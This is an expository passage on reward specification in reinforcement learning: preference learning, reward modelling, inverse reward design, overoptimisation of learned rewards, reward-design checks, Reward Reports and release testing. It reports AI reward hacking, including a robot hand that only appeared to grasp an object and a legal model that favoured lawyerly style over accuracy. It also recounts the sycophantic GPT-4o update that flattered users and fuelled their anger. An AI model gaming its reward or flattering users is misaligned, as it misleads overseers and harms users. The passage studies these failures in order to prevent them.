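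People took three to five seconds per comparison, and experiments needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against about \$25 for computing. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the agent collected about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

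OpenAI also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to hold the hand in front of the object, and the people watching approved because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Their approval was a misleading measurement, like the reading from the thermometer above the heater. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

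Other quantities cannot be seen in a video. The usual rewards for these robot tasks penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching cannot see torque. An engineer who cares about torque has to show it beside the video, as with the care robot's contact force, or keep a written term for it in the reward.

### Reward modelling

Leike and colleagues developed this approach into a general proposal called reward modelling. A model learns from the user's feedback what the user wants, and a separate agent learns how to achieve it. The feedback can be comparisons, demonstrations, examples of finished work or a mixture. Because the reward model supplies the reward at every step, the user does not have to judge every action. An engineer can also later replace the agent with a better one and keep the reward model.

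The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a passenger can tell a smooth ride from a rough one without knowing how to drive.

When a result is too long or too technical for a person to judge alone, Leike and colleagues suggest training simpler agents to help. If an agent writes a novel, for instance, others could summarise the plot and check the grammar, and people could train those helpers by the same method. It is an open question whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate. The main agent may also sacrifice any aspect of the work that no helper is assigned to check. Leike and colleagues call exploitation of the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

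### Inverse reward design

A designer's written reward also contains information, even if it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. Her formula still gives lava a value by accident, so a robot that follows it literally may drive through lava.

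Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind, and $w$ a candidate for the weights she really wants. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under her reward, and adds up each attribute along the way to get the totals $\tilde\phi$. For a finite list of rewards that she could have written, with totals $\phi_i$, its belief in each candidate is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i}}\; P(w)$$

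$P(w)$ is the robot's belief about $w$ before it sees her reward, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The fraction is large if her reward leads to better behaviour, judged by $w$, than the alternative rewards would.

Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one across six squares of dirt and one across four squares, three of them grass. Every square costs 1. She could have written a reward that ignores grass, but she wrote one with a penalty of 2 per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. With $\beta = 1$, the robot reasons as follows:

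- If grass really costs 2, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −10. Alice would then write the penalty with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.
- If grass does not matter, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and she would write the penalty with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12%.

A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely is now 89% sure that grass matters. Its belief about lava does not change, because neither route contains lava and every candidate weight for it fits Alice's choice equally well.

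Now the robot reaches a new map. A straight route has four squares, two of them lava, and a detour has eight squares of dirt. Suppose the robot considers three weights for a lava square equally likely: −10, 0 (the value in Alice's formula) and +10.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

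A robot that is uncertain about the reward but maximises its average still goes straight through the lava, just like one that takes Alice's formula literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

In their simulated grids, the training maps had no lava and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used these measurements directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier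 could mistake lava for the target.

The cautious detour would leave the robot 4 points worse off if the unfamiliar squares were harmless, and 24 points worse off if they were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones, and suggest that it could ask the designer about them. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which is slow in a complex environment. And it can find the true reward, or something close to it, only if the designer's list of attributes can express it.

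### When an agent exploits a learned reward

A reward that a model has learned from people is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how this can happen to a reward that looks accurate. A language model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Learned reward |
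|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly, and a test on ordinary output would seldom include the bad one. Now suppose the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The averages are:

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping the bad one | Learned reward | True acceptability |
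|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it replaces fair answers with good ones, but heavy selection finds the bad answer, just as the thorough search found the bad heater policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the true reward in their experiments first rose with the square root of the distance that training had moved the model from its starting point, then declined.

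The decline can come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model being trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 other questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal phrases. Any scoring method that favours a lawyerly style over a correct answer encourages this, whether a person wrote the method or a model learned it.

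A flawed reward does not always harm performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer leaves their ranking intact, so the harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares rewards that reverse the ranking of the best answers with rewards that reverse the ranking of the worst. When the errors were among the best answers, the model's results looked acceptable while it stayed near its starting point but collapsed as it moved further away. Ranking the best answers accurately was enough to guide training well.

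### Limiting the exploitation

Designers can keep asking for comparisons as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Leike and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new Atari agent from scratch. The agent's estimated reward kept rising while its game score plummeted.

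People can correct such loopholes by making new comparisons, but this takes more of their time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that each further round of retraining brings a smaller gain. The results in *Chasing the Tail* indicate that comparisons between the agent's best outputs are the most useful.

Another method is to estimate how uncertain the learned reward is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. If three models score an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the system might use the lowest score. This fails when the models all make the same mistake. If all three were trained on judgments from people who saw the robot hand from the same camera angle, they would probably all wrongly score it as grasping the object.

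A system that always assumes the lowest score also misses opportunities, as the robot on the detour did. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for protecting against regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. In the lava example, going straight risks a regret of 16 and the detour risks 24, so a robot that minimises its greatest regret would drive through the lava. Minimising regret may be reasonable when choosing between answers, but an engineer whose robot could be destroyed would want the worst-case rule or a much larger penalty for lava.

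A designer can also limit how far the agent moves from a trusted starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual way is to subtract a penalty for the distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the agent's choices differ from those of the starting policy, and grows quickly if the agent often does something the starting policy rarely did. In the example with three answers, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 keeps the bad answer at about 4% of output and raises the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.82. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the model gives the bad answer almost every time.

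The right limit is hard to know in advance. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell by a third while the divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit that seemed strict could have allowed the whole decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that earlier research often took the learned reward as given, without examining how much divergence its training data could support. A designer can stop training when accuracy starts to fall, but this again requires a measure not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements as one such measure for the final system.

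### Choosing a source for an engineering task

The best source depends on whether people can do the task, recognise good results or list the conditions in which the agent will work.

| Source | Suitable when | Human time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A skilled person or existing controller can do the task | An expert's working time, or little if records exist | Many rewards fit, and the expert's habits come with them |
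| Comparisons | People can recognise good behaviour but not produce it | 30 minutes to 5 hours in the 2017 experiments, more if training continues | People miss what they cannot see |
| A written reward as evidence | The designer knows where the reward was meant to apply | Little beyond writing the reward, plus answers to any questions | The agent avoids harmless novelties too |

Designers can combine these sources. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recommends comparisons for machines with many joints and an unfamiliar shape, which people find hard to steer. It also describes a method that first trains an agent on human demonstrations, then treats every demonstration as better than the agent's own attempts. This speeds up early learning, but the assumption becomes false once the agent surpasses the person. Designers can also use comparisons to test a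 hand-written reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a measure for doing this.

For the Darmstadt heating network, demonstrations would be easy to collect, since the old rule-based controller produces them every day. But a reward inferred from them would reproduce the old compromise between cost and wear. An engineer could express a better compromise through comparisons, but a two-second clip of a heating system shows nothing, so the engineer would need to compare charts of whole days. At a minute each, 700 comparisons would take nearly 12 hours. If every chart were different, they would also require 1,400 days of operation, most of which would have to come from the simulator, with its errors. The engineers could instead keep their written reward and record the temperatures, prices and loads for which they designed it. When conditions moved outside that range, the agent could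 hand control back to the old rules, losing any savings it might have made.

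## Checking a reward function before and after deployment

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training an agent on it. One way is to take a few runs that everyone would rank in the same order, calculate the return of each, and check whether the returns follow that order. This requires only the reward function and some arithmetic, and it works for both handwritten rewards and rewards learned from people.

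Knox and colleagues include this test in a list of eight checks, which they applied to 19 publications on learned driving. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, and nobody has shown that this is safe | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely showed it to be safe |
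| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one run is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 were too lenient |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that earns reward | One mild case, in a racing game |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters is not in the formula | Not counted |
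| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make an agent perform better | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

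### Shaping in the published rewards

To apply the first check, a designer asks whether each term measures an outcome or a way of achieving it. Collisions and fuel use are outcomes. Staying in the middle of the lane, keeping away from other cars and not changing lanes are ways of driving that usually help. If the weights are right, an agent that uses more fuel to avoid a collision improves the overall result, but one that stays in its lane to earn a bonus may make it worse, for example by remaining beside an erratic driver.

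None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Two of the eight papers acknowledged the shaping, and only one discussed its harm. In that paper, the racing cars kept to the centre of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the best line. Most of the eight papers did not report the agents' returns. Without those returns, a reader cannot tell whether an agent crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward made crashing worthwhile.

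In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing the true reward first and keeping any hints in a second function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the true return falls, the hints are probably teaching the agent the wrong behavior.

### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and these are five of them:

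| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The first three rewards give the crash a higher score than the parked car. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that completely wrecks the car, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the deduction. In the third task, the formula penalizes a parked car throughout the six-minute time limit for not moving at the target speed, and these penalties add up to far more than the 50-point penalty for a collision.

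Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result. They also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used to train their agents and which can make a distant crash matter even less.

### The collision rate a reward allows

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. In an example from Knox's slides, completing the trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, though few passengers would prefer it.

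The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking have equal expected returns. Suppose a full trip earns 1, the car earns progress in proportion to distance, and a crash costs $c$. A crash halfway then has a return of $\tfrac12 - c$, and a parked car gets 0. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the returns are equal when

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\left(\tfrac12 - c\right) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = c - \tfrac12$$

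The left side of the second equation is the number of completed trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives a threshold of exactly $c$ trips' worth of driving per collision. With 10 km trips and $c = 10$, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages less than one collision per 100 km. To require no more than one per 100,000 km, the designer would have to set $c$ to 10,000. If $c$ is below 0.5, even a car that is sure to crash halfway scores higher than one that stays parked.

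The standard set by a given $c$ depends on trip length. On 1 km trips, $c = 10$ allows one collision per 10 km. A penalty for standing still also weakens the standard. If a parked car loses 1 point, the 10 km trips break even at one collision per 47.5 km instead of one per 100 km, with the same crash penalty.

For the junction reward in the table, driving and parking break even at about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is only 20 metres long, so this is one collision per 0.11 km. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, at one per 1.02 km. (The appendix prints its crash return as −516, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to 1.02 km.)

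Knox and colleagues compared these rates with human driving. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of that age. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Under the crowd reward, driving would still score higher than parking if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so it shouldn't be held to road standards. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, but it could be far off without changing the conclusion about the crowd reward.

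The break-even rate doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. A crash still lowers the return under most of these rewards, so a capable agent will avoid one if it can do so without giving up other reward. The low penalty matters when the agent has to give up reward to avoid a crash, for example by waiting longer at a junction.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

One practical argument for a low crash penalty is that a high one can stop a beginner from practicing. If $c$ is 10,000, an agent that crashes on every second trip loses an average of about 5,000 points per trip, so it may correctly learn not to drive at all.

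Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use explicit shaping to help the agent early in training. They add that no fixed low penalty solves the problem, because the right penalty for learning depends on how well the agent already drives. The beginner breaks even with parking at $c = 1.5$, while an agent that completes 100 trips per crash breaks even at 100.5. They suggest setting the true penalty by the risk people would accept on the road, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the agent improves, so that the final agent learns from the true reward.

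They suggested this schedule but did not test it. When Tracey and colleagues gradually tightened their tokamak reward, the results did not improve significantly, so a designer should not assume that an agent will adapt smoothly to a changing penalty.

Training software can also shrink a high penalty, because some programs clip every reward to a range such as −1 to 1. Suppose a car receives 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision, with no reward for progress. Without clipping, driving breaks even at a million successful trips per crash, but clipping lowers that number to one.

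### Faults in individual terms

A reward term can measure a real outcome and still describe it poorly. If progress towards the destination is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service. A better measure would depend on what the passenger could do if dropped off at each place along the way, which the car usually doesn't know.

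Redundant terms can also distort a reward. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair bills, the reward counts damage to the car twice. The designer cannot delete either term, because collisions also hurt people and repair bills also reflect ordinary wear. The solution is to count repair costs from collisions in only one of the terms.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. Government agencies already price small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used \$11.6 million per life in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth \$10, one death cancels out the value of 1.16 million trips, so driving would break even at about one death per 11.6 million km, before counting any other costs. People may find that figure unacceptable, but because it is explicit, they can dispute it.

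### Scoring a reward against human rankings

The crash and the parked car are one pair of runs. A designer with many such pairs can count how often the reward agrees with people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person says which run in each pair is better, and the software calculates both returns with the proposed reward and discount factor. The score is

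$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person calls equal. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. If the reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and has no ties, it scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The person doesn't have to rank every run, so the method also works with incomplete rankings.

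*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They saw 15 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had judged. After every change of weights, all eleven saw the returns of both clips in each pair, and six of them also saw the alignment score. Nobody trained an agent while choosing weights.

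The researchers then trained five agents on each participant's final reward and tested each reward with 125 landings. With the alignment score, an average of 63% of landings reached the pad, compared with 20% without it. Participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower mental workload. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The study is small, and the averages don't show how uneven the results were. The group without the score had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more person with a working reward would have doubled the group's average. But the study was a demanding test of the score, because both groups could see which pairs their reward got wrong, and the other group's only addition was a single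 number summarizing their progress.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the score. For each pair, the model's credit depends on

$$\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\bigr)$$

where $G_1$ is the return of the run that the person preferred, $G_2$ is the return of the other, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the credit changes. The value always lies between −1 and 1, so one mislabelled pair can do only limited damage. The usual training method for comparisons has no such limit. On three standard tasks, the new method matched or beat the usual one, and in Gran Turismo 7 it produced more distinct driving styles. A designer who trains a reward this way needs fresh pairs to check it.

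The coefficient treats every disagreement as equally serious. A reward that ranks 14 of 15 pairs correctly scores 0.87, whether its one mistake is to misorder two similar landings or to rank a crash above a parked car. The coefficient also covers only the behaviour in the chosen runs. Designers should therefore examine the most important pairs individually, and add new pairs when a trained agent does something unexpected.

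### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Designers sometimes want to compare two reward functions directly, for example an approved one and a proposed revision. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, since rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that ignores such differences when they don't affect behaviour and doesn't require training an agent.

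EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. For a step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a designer adds a potential-based bonus to $R$, the average in brackets changes by exactly the opposite amount, so the bonus disappears. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over many steps and converts it into a distance:

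$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect the correlation. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), this lets EPIC identify equivalent rewards even when their values differ.

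A small EPIC distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. In experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well agents trained on it would do, even in environments not used to learn the reward.

However, according to Knox's slides, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when runs end at different times. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10. Adding 2 to every reward changes these to 1 and 12, so with little discounting the agent does better by never reaching the goal. An EPIC calculation that covers only the steps before the run ends would give these two reward functions a distance of zero.

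Pairing random states can also produce impossible steps, in which a car parked at the kerb is moving at full speed across town a moment later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for steps so unlike its training data, and proposes a comparison that accounts for the system's dynamics.

EPIC's main limit for engineers is that it needs a second reward function for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues chose the alignment coefficient for their study partly because nobody could supply a true reward. EPIC is more useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where researchers know the true reward, or for checking whether a revision changed a reward function more than its author intended.

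### Why a good objective can become wrong

A reward function can pass all these checks and still become unsuitable after deployment, because the machine changes, people respond to it or the developer changes the objective.

*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* gives the example of a damaged actuator. An engineer who knew about the damage would choose a larger effort weight to spare the actuator. Suppose the motor of the one-kilogram cart could safely push with 2 N when new but only 1 N once worn. By Bryson's rule, the effort weight should rise from 0.25 to 1, and the gain on position should fall from 20 to 10 newtons per metre. For this cart, the optimal gain on position depends only on the weights. An adaptive controller that detects the motor's loss of strength but keeps the old weights will therefore still use a gain of 20.

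The paper suggests that the engineer supply a rule for calculating the weights from the machine's estimated state, instead of fixed weights. The controller could then update its model and its objective together. This adds one line to the paper's algorithm, but the engineer has to decide in advance how the objective should respond to each kind of damage.

People can also change a system by adapting to it. If the office workers at the cold desk buy a fan heater, it may warm the thermometer enough for the agent to turn its own heating down. The agent's reward goes up because its heating uses less electricity, even though the building's total consumption may rise.

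The effect can be much larger when the agent acts on people directly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses video recommendations. YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, with more than 70% of views coming from recommendations, while critics accused it of promoting disturbing children's videos and political extremism. Viewers presumably don't open the site to spend as much time there as possible. What the system shows them also affects their later choices, so it partly shapes the data it learns from.

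Gilbert and colleagues note that such sites mostly used conventional machine learning rather than reinforcement learning. But a company follows much the same process as reinforcement learning when it repeatedly retrains a model, measures viewing time and keeps the changes that raise it, with engineers making some of the choices.

Measures used to monitor a system after release can also mislead. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a safety driver takes over or the car's autonomous mode switches off. As Knox and colleagues point out, a cautious safety driver intervenes more often and prevents more collisions, so the car looks worse by its intervention count and better by its collision count. Regulators learn more from the two counts together, though neither accounts for how difficult the roads were.

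### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

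OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. The company also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new signal to a reward function can change which answer scores highest, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest criticism 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest criticism scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The order reverses at about 29%.

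Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was weak evidence because it had much the same bias as the new reward. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they may also prefer a flattering model in a trial. The expert testers' judgments were the more independent measure. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

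### Keeping a record of the choices

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a Reward Report for each system, recording its objective and the reasons for it. The report lists the kinds of feedback the system uses and the performance measures the designers considered. It explains why they chose the system's observations, actions and rewards. It also states what would require a new version, such as a change in the system's performance or surroundings.

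The proposal builds on model cards, which document trained models, and datasheets, which document datasets. Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs its own kind of document because many of its risks come from how designers specify the task, before the system produces any output. They group the design choices under four headings: how far ahead the system plans, what it is rewarded for, what information it receives, and how it interacts with other learning agents.

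For the Darmstadt heating network, a report could state that the reward includes energy and maintenance costs but has no separate term for emissions. It could also record the gas and electricity prices used to set the weights, and require a review if those prices changed substantially. An engineer who took over the plant years later would then know which numbers were based on actual prices and which on someone's judgement.

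Gilbert and colleagues also want outsiders, including trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups, to use the reports, and recommend them as part of continuous oversight of systems in safety-critical fields. At present, outsiders often lack even basic facts. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions.

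A record helps only if somebody acts on it. A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have listed the new signal from user ratings, and might have prompted someone to ask what that signal would reward. But OpenAI released the update after hearing its testers' concerns.

### A test for release

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal way to decide whether a trained agent is ready for an industrial plant. The engineer first writes a deployment contract that specifies the conditions the agent must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure, and the conventional controller that takes over if the agent is not approved. In the paper's experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with problems like noisy sensors, delays and drift. An agent counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the conditions.

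The method has three stages:

1. The software tests the agent in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the border between success and failure, especially those that the contract makes likely.
2. A second model uses these results to estimate the agent's risk, $\hat p$. The researchers compare such estimates with the known results of 500 other agents to find a safety margin $q$.
3. The software approves the agent if $\hat p + q$ is at most 0.05 and rejects it if $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and the conventional controller runs the plant.

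With a margin of 0.02, for example, the software would approve an agent with an estimated risk of 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.08.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The false-go rate is the share of approved agents that turned out to be unsafe. Coverage is the share of agents that received a definite yes or no.

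| Method | False-go rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning agent (PPO), no release test | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| Robust conventional controller | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Best rival release test | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The option to abstain made the largest difference. Without it, the false-go rate rose to 16.4%. But the fallback, a more cautious version of the robust conventional controller, also carries risk, as that controller's figures show.

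The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the measured result. Under the guarantee, at most 10% of all candidate agents will be both approved and unsafe. If the software approved 20 out of 100 agents, half of those 20 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only if the new agent comes from the same kind of training as the 500 used for calibration.

The test also relies on a hand-written objective. It scores each simulated run by starting at 1 and subtracting three terms, weighted 0.5 for how often the plant breaks its limits, 0.3 for the severity of the worst cases and 0.2 for recovery time. A score below 0.8 is a failure. Breaking the limits 20% of the time lowers the score as much as taking half the run to recover. Changing the weights by 20% moved the false-go rate by about 1.2 percentage points, so the result does not depend heavily on their exact values.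 The three terms may still omit something an operator cares about.

The result depends much more on whether the contract describes the real plant. The false-go rate rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration on recent data lowered the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. Because all these tests took place in simulation, Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and first running the agent in shadow mode, in which it calculates actions while the existing controller stays in charge. Shadow mode can show engineers where the agent would act differently from the controller, but it can't show how the plant would respond to those actions.

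## Whether the objective is the main obstacle

Jang and colleagues' release test depended much more on whether the simulated conditions matched the plant than on the weights in its score. An engineering team could therefore get its objective right and still fail for other reasons. Researchers can find out how much the objective matters by changing only the objective, or by keeping it fixed while something else changes.

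### The drone-racing experiments

In drone racing, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three kinds of controller:

- **Trajectory tracking:** software spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight for a mathematical model of the drone. In the air, the controller minimises a quadratic cost for straying from where the plan puts the drone at each moment.
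- **Contouring control:** the controller follows a planned path but has no timetable. Its objective combines distance travelled along the path with a penalty for leaving it.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the agent has no planned path and learns in simulation from a reward for approaching the next gate.

The learning agent's reward at step $k$ is

$$r_k = \|g - p_{k-1}\| - \|g - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

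where $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating. The agent also loses 10 for a collision and gains 10 for finishing the race. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, used to design all three | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
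| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method in the simulator that matched its plan, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The plan uses all the available power, which leaves little for correcting errors. Earlier researchers had made both conventional methods, trajectory tracking and contouring control, work on real drones by giving up speed. Trajectory tracking with reduced thrust completed every lap, in 6.12 seconds, and a contouring controller tuned by an expert averaged 5.8 seconds.

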